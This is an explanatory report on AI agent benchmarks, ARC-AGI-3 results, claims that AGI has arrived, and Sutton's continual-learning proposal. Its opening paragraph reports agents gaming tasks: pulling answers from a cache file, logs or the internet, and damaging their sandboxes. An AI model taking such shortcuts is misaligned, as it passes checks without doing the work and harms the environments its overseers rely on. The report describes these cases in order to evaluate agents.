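Artificial tasks also have weaknesses that agents can exploit. When Composer 2.5 had to restore a deleted feature, it once recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. DeepSeek's agents searched for answers in log files and on the internet, and some damaged their sandboxes in the process. DeepSeek responded by restricting file and network access and counting a crash as a failure, but Huang and colleagues say that no single measure can prevent all such behavior. These measures close known gaps, and a more capable agent may find others.

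### How well the agents work

Scores depend heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completes 90.6% of the command-line tasks in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench but only 31.2% of those in version 4.0, many of which require expert scientific knowledge. The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

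METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It records how long human experts take on each task and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. In the standard version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is:

P = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^b )

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off with task length. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 92% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can reliably complete 12-hour tasks, or that it takes 12 hours to complete them.

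In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at twelve hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test, few of which were very long. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally. METR (2026) had revised the set of tasks only that January.

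The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but including failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

Tenfold increases in task length are not all equally hard to achieve, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

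*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and some with no clear-cut answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack the automatic check that supplies most of the reward in training coding agents.

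## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that general intelligence has arrived

Companies train coding agents on thousands of tasks that resemble the work they will later do. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions, to test how AI systems perform without that preparation. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia said AGI was here.

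### The two earlier tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, published the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorized answers don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the new games, reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that had only been pretrained scored poorly regardless of size. Scores rose in 2024, when systems began to adapt to each puzzle. Some competition entries briefly retrained their weights on each puzzle's examples and reached 53.5%, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoned at length before answering.

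ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry that year solved 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 winner solved 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the right color for each number in the grid in its reasoning, although the prompt never explained the color code. A model can also score well without broad ability. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only 7 million weights and no language pretraining that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1.

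### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25, tests commercial models on another 55, and reserves the rest for its competition. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The game does not advance until the player acts. ARC Prize tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide.

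The test targets four abilities, and a game called cd82 requires all of them. The player uses one key to turn a bucket and another to dip it in paint, aiming to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen. The player has to press keys to find out what they do (exploration), work out that the bucket's position determines where the paint goes (modeling), guess that the pattern in the corner is the target (goal-setting), and choose the right series of turns and dips (planning and execution). Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

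The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

S = (h / a)²

Here, a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. One that finishes all six levels but needs twice as many actions scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed to understand a game or that it understood the game slowly.

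### What the human baseline measures

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each person saw it only once. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, because it kept only the games that met this threshold.

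The table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 individual attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. The rate was higher for the game cd82, which 8 of 11 people finished.

The baseline h is a median that leaves out everyone who gave up on the level. In the forum post *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose a measure that guaranteed high human scores. That is too harsh about ARC Prize's purpose, which was to find out whether people can learn these games at all. But the exclusion does affect how to read the scores. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%, so a system could match an ordinary person well before it reached 100%.

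### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on the private games rose in eight months from almost nothing to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* gives a single figure for each model, which for most of the recent leaders is the one from the more favorable harness. ARC Prize's report on Astra and Faisal's article supply the scores with the standard one:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
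|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Models outside the leading group stayed far behind. In October DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC test but 5.8% on the games.

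The spring models usually noticed what their actions did but could not use that knowledge. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step which key turns the bucket and by its sixth which key dips it, but it never combined the two. The models often mistook a game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger, and GPT-5.5 took cd82 for a simulation of falling sand. They could also win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level with a mistaken idea of what a click does, then kept to that idea on the second level, where it no longer worked.

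### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the model's visible notes but discards its private reasoning after every action. In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarized the history when it grew too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens.

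ARC Prize used a minimal harness because it wanted every model to face the same conditions and had seen specially built harnesses produce misleading scores. A harness built with particular games in mind can contain part of the solution. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games. OpenAI was already using them in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, and says it trains its models to reason with access to their earlier thoughts. The standard harness therefore tests these models in conditions they were not trained for. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to cope with such conditions, but since September it has published results for both the standard harness and OpenAI's settings.

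The choice of harness affected Astra's scores more than its level of reasoning effort did. ARC Prize ran the model at six effort levels, and its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's. The 96.7% came from the run with reasoning effort set to "none". That run presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of its advantage over the standard harness probably came from how OpenAI's harness handles the rest of the history. In the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because, with private reasoning switched off, Astra put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

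The technology news site TNW concluded in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. That comparison is fair, but the headline overstates the harness's role. Astra's near-perfect score required both a better model and a harness that gave the model memory. With the same two settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games.

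Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses and did not change during play, so everything it learned about a game was held outside the network, in text or stored reasoning. Sol had already used the memory features in July, and they played no part in the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness. That rise must have some other cause, such as a different network, more reinforcement learning or better training data. ARC Prize's report does not describe Astra's network or training, so the scores are not evidence for or against a new architecture in the narrow sense.

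### How Astra played

Astra wrote its notes in a compact notation of its own that mixed algebra and code. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Others listed planned changes to a mechanism in order, or matched each operation to the position of its button. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, though ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise.

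At its highest effort and with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected before the launch that an AI able to finish a game would still need many more tries than a person. Instead, leading models tended either to miss the point of a game entirely or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

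In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no coding tools or even scratch paper, so ARC Prize treats this as a test of the model and its tools together.

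Older models could do much the same with a harness that prompted them to. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves, and plan with it, all without changing the models' weights. *Memento 3* (2026) used a similar method, with a written rulebook that the system turns into code, and cleared all 25 public games in 44% as many actions as humans took. Using its learned model of Atari's Pong, the system also won three games 21–0 without calling the language model during play.

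Both results are for the public games, which are easier and which the designers could study. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. According to ARC Prize (2026), one entrant in its open-source competition found that success on the public games did not reliably predict a system's leaderboard rank. Still, writing down rules and testing them evidently helps a great deal, and Astra seems to have needed less prompting to do it.

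### Open systems that learn through files

Entries to the ARC Prize competition must run offline on limited hardware, and winners must publish their code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the games. It uses an open model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics processor. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%.

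Frieder's agents make a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. They write confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, which remain available when the model's context fills up. Playing the games does not update the model's weights. However, Frieder retrained the model beforehand with reinforcement learning for one submitted version, which switches to the retrained weights after six of its nine hours. The system also depends on many choices Frieder made specifically for this contest, so its score reflects that engineering as well as the model's ability to learn.

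*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tracked what a coding agent keeps as it plays. The agent reused its scripts within a game, but when it moved to another game it abandoned most of them and kept the general rules. It never deleted its log of what happened, so it could work out a correct belief again after dropping it. Its worst mistake was to carry over a fixed number, such as a coordinate, to a game where it no longer applied.

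It is less clear that these memories make an agent a better learner. *Continual-ARC* (2026) found that one way of carrying memory forward cut the cost of repeating tasks by 37% on ARC-AGI-2 and 13% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with starting fresh. It saved nothing on tasks the agent had not seen. The model played each series of tasks only once, so the tests could have missed small benefits, but the result suggests that the memories mostly preserved solutions. A person who has played twenty unfamiliar games has usually become better at figuring out new ones. Whether an agent needs to change its weights to gain that kind of skill is disputed, and the ARC scores don't settle it.

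### "AGI has arrived"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra's release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

The claim fails by the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra succeeded on only about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of agents. Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 also did not extend to everything else. TNW notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced, with gains in some areas and losses in others.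 If Astra had crossed a threshold of generality, the improvement would probably have been wider.

The claim is more plausible under a weaker definition, but that definition also puts the arrival of general intelligence much earlier. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models. They were general because they could do things nobody had trained them to do, even if they did them badly, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On this view, Astra improved general intelligence, and September 2026 has no special importance. Agüera y Arcas is right that breadth and level of ability are separate, but being able to respond to an open-ended range of requests is not the same as being able to learn most tasks a person can learn.

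Other researchers doubt that current systems are general at all. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading. This is a fair objection to ARC Prize's measure, which does not count what Astra had read beforehand. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, had been using Astra and said it worked faster than he could but did nothing he couldn't do himself. That is a strange reason to deny general intelligence, because doing whatever a capable person can do would satisfy most definitions of it. Goertzel's other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is more relevant but rests on his impression rather than a measurement.

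### Why ARC Prize did not agree

ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." Critics could accuse ARC Prize of changing its standard for AGI. When it published the human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra then closed the gap shown in that data, by ARC Prize's own measure of efficiency.

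Still, the refusal is consistent with what ARC Prize said at the launch, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Failing these games was good evidence that a system could not learn the way people do, so Astra's success removed one of the best arguments against the claim that general intelligence has arrived. But it shows only that Astra can learn games of this kind.

ARC Prize also stresses that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one try can be enough to learn it. Most real tasks are less predictable. Suppose one way of wording an offer persuades 60% of customers and another persuades 50%. By the usual statistical standards, it takes nearly 400 tries of each to tell them apart reliably. An agent that is very good at learning from a single observation could go badly wrong there. Real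 situations also change while the agent is thinking, and people respond to what it does.

In a closed-ended game, every level has a definite end, and the game shows when the player has reached it. Someone asked to improve a school or write a good history has no such signal and must decide what counts as success. The player must discover each game's goal, which most tests don't require, but a designer has always put one there. People finished a game in about eight minutes, so the test also provides little evidence about learning over weeks or months.

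These limits count against inferring general intelligence from the score, but they don't show that Astra would fail at messier tasks. Its results on real software and office work are better evidence about that, and they are mixed.

### Proposed tests of general intelligence

The AGI Society, a research organization, compared Astra with tests of general intelligence proposed before it existed and found that none was generally accepted. Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built the machine. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested having a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. A system could pass any one of these tests and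 fail the others. Several of the abilities they require had not been tested in Astra.

The comparison also raises the question of which system to credit. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. As the AGI Society says, an ability that OpenAI demonstrates with several models is not necessarily an ability of Astra.

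The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, answered Huang with a test he had devised with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The test has ten very different tasks, and completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. They include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and turning written mathematical proofs into ones that a computer can check. Astra's results are encouraging for the video game and proof tasks, although ARC-AGI-3's games are far simpler than most commercial ones.

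This test is much harder to pass through specialized training than a single benchmark, because one system must do many unrelated things. But three of the ten tasks require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays, and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. A system that fails all three can complete at most seven tasks, so it cannot pass. Almost no human could pass either. The test is therefore a reasonable check on Huang's claim if AGI means matching the best people at everything, but it is far too demanding for a primitive general intelligence.

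ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

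## Sutton's OaK proposal: agents that keep learning after release

Like almost all released language models, GPT-6 Astra has fixed weights, so it keeps what it learns during use in its context or in stored notes. Richard Sutton considers this a basic flaw and has proposed OaK (Options and Knowledge), a design in which an agent starts with no knowledge of its world and never stops learning.

A company could in principle keep training a released model on new data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, explains that this usually works badly because the new data have either too much influence or too little. At the time, the most common way to add a lot of new data was to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars.

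### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights. For example, a network might multiply each of two inputs by a weight and add the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly turns the inputs (1, 1) into 2. If it is then trained only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3, gradient descent raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, because the second input is 0. The network now gets the new example right but turns (1, 1) into 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new one alone never lowers the second weight.

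The usual remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, which means mixing old examples into the new training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that rehearsal can preserve a language model's earlier abilities as it learns new tasks, and that the model starts forgetting again without it.

Loss of plasticity is a separate problem in which a network gets worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers old ones. To measure it, Dohare and colleagues turned ImageNet into a long series of tasks. In each task, the network trained on 1,200 images to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and with some step sizes it did worse. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones, so the network itself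 must have become worse at learning.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognize five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain this result, because the network kept training on the old classes too.

The problem was even worse in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every episode. Its environment had not changed, but a reinforcement learning agent's data change whenever its behavior does, so it can still face a continual learning problem.

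Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never responded to any input. If a typical unit outputs zero for every input, no error signal reaches its weights, so gradient descent cannot revive it.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep replacing the least useful units during training. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

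u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 |h| Σ |w|

Here u is the unit's utility, h is its current output, and the sum is over its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. If its utility is 0.3 when it goes dormant, the utility falls to about 0.11 after 100 updates.

The algorithm gives the unit with the lowest utility new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb what the network already does. The new unit therefore has no utility at first, so the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. The algorithm rarely replaces units, and in the experiment with 100 classes it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

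This eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment, and when combined with a small penalty on large weights, it kept the walking robot improving for all 50 million steps. The penalty alone preserved plasticity on the ImageNet tasks but worked less well for the robot. Loss of plasticity in neural networks can therefore be avoided.

It is less clear how much the problem affects large language models. Dohare and colleagues used small networks because repeating the experiments with language models would have cost too much. They also say the loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, and a language model goes through only a handful of training stages.

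### The five steps of OaK

OaK is a plan for reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three distinguishing features: every component learns continually, each weight has its own step size that the agent tunes as it learns, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. Separate step sizes could in principle let the weights behind settled knowledge change slowly while others adapt quickly.

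MIT CSAIL, which hosted a lecture by Sutton in May 2026, describes the creation of abstractions as a cycle of five steps. Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby exploring toys, so a baby with a rattle can serve as the example:

1. The agent forms a feature, which is a signal that something is true of its situation. For the baby, the feature might be that the rattle is making its sound.
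2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. The baby learns to grip the rattle and shake it until the sound comes.
4. It learns what the option leads to, including the rewards along the way and the situation at the end. This is the "knowledge" in OaK's name.
5. It plans with these predictions, comparing whole options instead of single movements.

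The agent builds more abstract features from the ones that prove useful in planning, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*. For example, a baby who can make a sound at will may notice that it brings a parent, and can then learn to use it to call one.

Planning with options lets the agent look much further ahead. The value of an option that takes k steps and ends in state s′ is:

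R + γᵏ v(s′)

Here R is the discounted reward collected on the way. In the three-square corridor with a discount of 0.9, suppose the agent has learned the option of walking right until it reaches C. From A this takes two steps and earns no reward, and C is worth 1, so the option is worth 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. That matches the value the Bellman equation gave for A, but the agent needed only one prediction to find it. MuZero also planned with a learned model, but it had to predict every move in turn, and a plan for a day's work would contain far too many movements for that.

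Sutton wants the model to answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make a person happy, according to a Chinese report of his July talk (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). He thinks it is a mistake to build world models as simulators of low-level physics.

Sutton says nobody can build OaK yet. In The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he identifies two missing methods. One is a reliable way for deep networks to learn continually, which the agent needs to learn its options and predict their results. The other is a way to generate new features from existing ones, which is the first step of the cycle. He told the audience that "we don't have it yet" and that this was the main reason he could not show OaK working on a large scale.

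Sutton's 2020 paper *The FOAK Cycle for Model-based Life-long Learning* described almost the same loop of features, options and knowledge as OaK. He still thinks the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit in five pages of code. He may be right, but finding that code could still take decades.

### The Bitter Lesson and the big world

Sutton's case for OaK builds on "The Bitter Lesson", his 2019 essay on the history of AI. The essay argues that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs and did well for a while, then lost to general methods that could use more computing power. Its examples include chess and computer vision, where networks that learned their own image processing overtook programs with hand-written edge detectors.

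Language models only partly fit this argument. They improve with more computing power, which is consistent with the essay, but most of what they learn comes from text people wrote. Sutton told his MIT audience that language models are both an example and a counterexample, and that it remains to be seen whether something else will replace them.

His other main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Other people alone make it that complex, since each has a mind as complex as the agent's own. So whatever an agent learns before release is an approximation, which it has to keep correcting for the situations it meets. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed call synthetic training data "a big mistake" for related reasons. The hypothesis also counts against the plan of Sutton's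 former student David Silver, whose company wants to train an agent in a purpose-built world.

According to the podcast's summary, Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. This can only be an informal judgment, because there is no unit for measuring the parts of intelligence. His estimate is milder than his description of large-scale pretraining as a "dead end" for superintelligence.

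In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab to pursue these ideas. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton said in his July talk that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

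Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments are evidence about plasticity but not about forgetting, because they either measured performance only on the task the network had just learned or kept the old examples in the training set.

Sutton's criticism of language models is also open to challenge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that imitation gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience, because the model then gets some answers right, which training can reinforce. Sutton disagreed. "To be a prior for something, there has to be a real thing," he said in Patel's *Richard Sutton*. He objected that text records what people did but doesn't supply a goal that would make one action right and another wrong. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports Patel's view, since its reinforcement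 learning started from a pretrained network that could already solve some of the problems. Patel concludes in *Thoughts on Sutton* that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary.

In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output. Three months later OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Sutton's argument was wrong as a general claim, but it may hold up better outside mathematics, which has unusually reliable ways to check an answer.

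### Memory in context and memory in weights

Agents may be able to keep learning without changes to their networks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on the interview, replies that continual learning can be a property of a whole system, including its notes and tools. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) develops this approach. The base model stays fixed, and the agent improves by recording what happened, refining its strategies and resolving contradictions in its memory. However, the memory accumulates errors and irrelevant material as it grows, and lessons from one kind of task can hurt performance on another.

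*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* accepts that an agent with external memory can retain what it learns, but denies that reasoning over a temporary context counts as continual learning. It also points out that a model may overlook information in a long context, depending on where the information appears.

Notes work well for anything the agent can put into words, such as where a company keeps its invoices, but they are less suited to skills. Further training helped Javed and colleagues' Atari policies adjust to a second robot, and it is hard to imagine a written note doing the same.

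Frequent retraining could supply some of what notes cannot. If every company updated its models as often as Cursor can, a model's general knowledge would rarely be more than a few hours old. For knowledge that many users need, this would be almost as good as continual learning. It would still fall far short for knowledge that matters to only one user, such as a firm's own habits, because these would be a tiny part of the training data and the firm may not want to share them.

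### How much agents improve over a series of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much agents gain from experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

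The benchmark compares each agent with a copy that starts every question afresh:

gain = (with experience − without) / (maximum − without)

If an agent averages 0.4 with experience and 0.2 without, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. A gain of 100% is out of reach on a task like this, because even a perfect learner has to spend some queries finding out how the database works. Asawa and colleagues report these average gains over six kinds of task:

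| Form of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| The provider's coding harness | 23.9 | 14.6 |
| Mem0 (automatic storage and retrieval) | – | 20.2 |
| Notes that the model keeps | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| ACE (a playbook updated after each question) | – | 8.6 |

Keeping the whole history worked at least as well as any memory system, and ACE cost more than three times as much to run with GPT-5.4. Agents often repeated early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They clearly improved at predicting sales and monitoring radio signals, but even the best system learned almost nothing from repeated poker games or epidemiological studies.

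These results show that agents learn something from experience without changing their weights, but much less than the tasks allow. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights, so the results do not show that doing so would work better. The series were also short enough for agents to use the full history as memory, which would not be practical for a year's work. The models are also older than those that did well on ARC-AGI-3.

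The choice of tasks matters too. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series built so that earlier solutions would be useful later. The built series revealed clear differences between memory designs. In the ordinary series, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 related subtasks in each of five fields, reports a more favorable result. Working through the subtasks in order generally helped, though by very different amounts.

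Some of this weakness may come from a lack of training in using memory. *SCLATE* (2026) reports that adding a memory system did not reliably improve on the one already in an agent's harness. But training a model with 4 billion weights to use its harness and memory raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 16.7 points, and the model read far fewer lines of each file. On a separate test with tasks it had not trained on, its accuracy rose by up to 11.8 points. If larger models respond similarly, ordinary training before release could make notes considerably more useful.

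### Language models that change their weights

OaK would discard pretraining, but other researchers are trying to add continual learning to pretrained language models. Reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation here. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some by imitation and some with GRPO, then tested them on unrelated tasks. When the models were about equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation had lost a good deal. A robot-control model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern.

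A smaller experiment suggests why. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could answer with any digit of the same parity. If it sees a 4 and answers "8", it is already correct, so reinforcement learning has no reason to change that answer. An imitation dataset might label every even digit "2", and training on it changes the network's behavior much more for the same accuracy. The size of this change, measured as KL divergence on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models.

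When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that required the least change, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Old skills therefore survive because the model learns from answers it already tends to give, not because of reward itself. Learning this way also makes it harder to teach the model something entirely foreign to it. These experiments each added only one new task, and reinforcement learning can still fail over a long run, as it did with the walking robot.

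Google's researchers have changed the architecture as well. *Nested Learning* (2025) introduces a model called Hope, whose memory has several levels that change at different rates. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a phase that uses a form of distillation to move what the model has learned in context into slowly changing weights. The model then "dreams", training on material it has generated itself. The paper reports consistent gains on tests that include absorbing new knowledge and continual learning. Google has presented the method as research, however, and Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, still describes language models as largely static after release.

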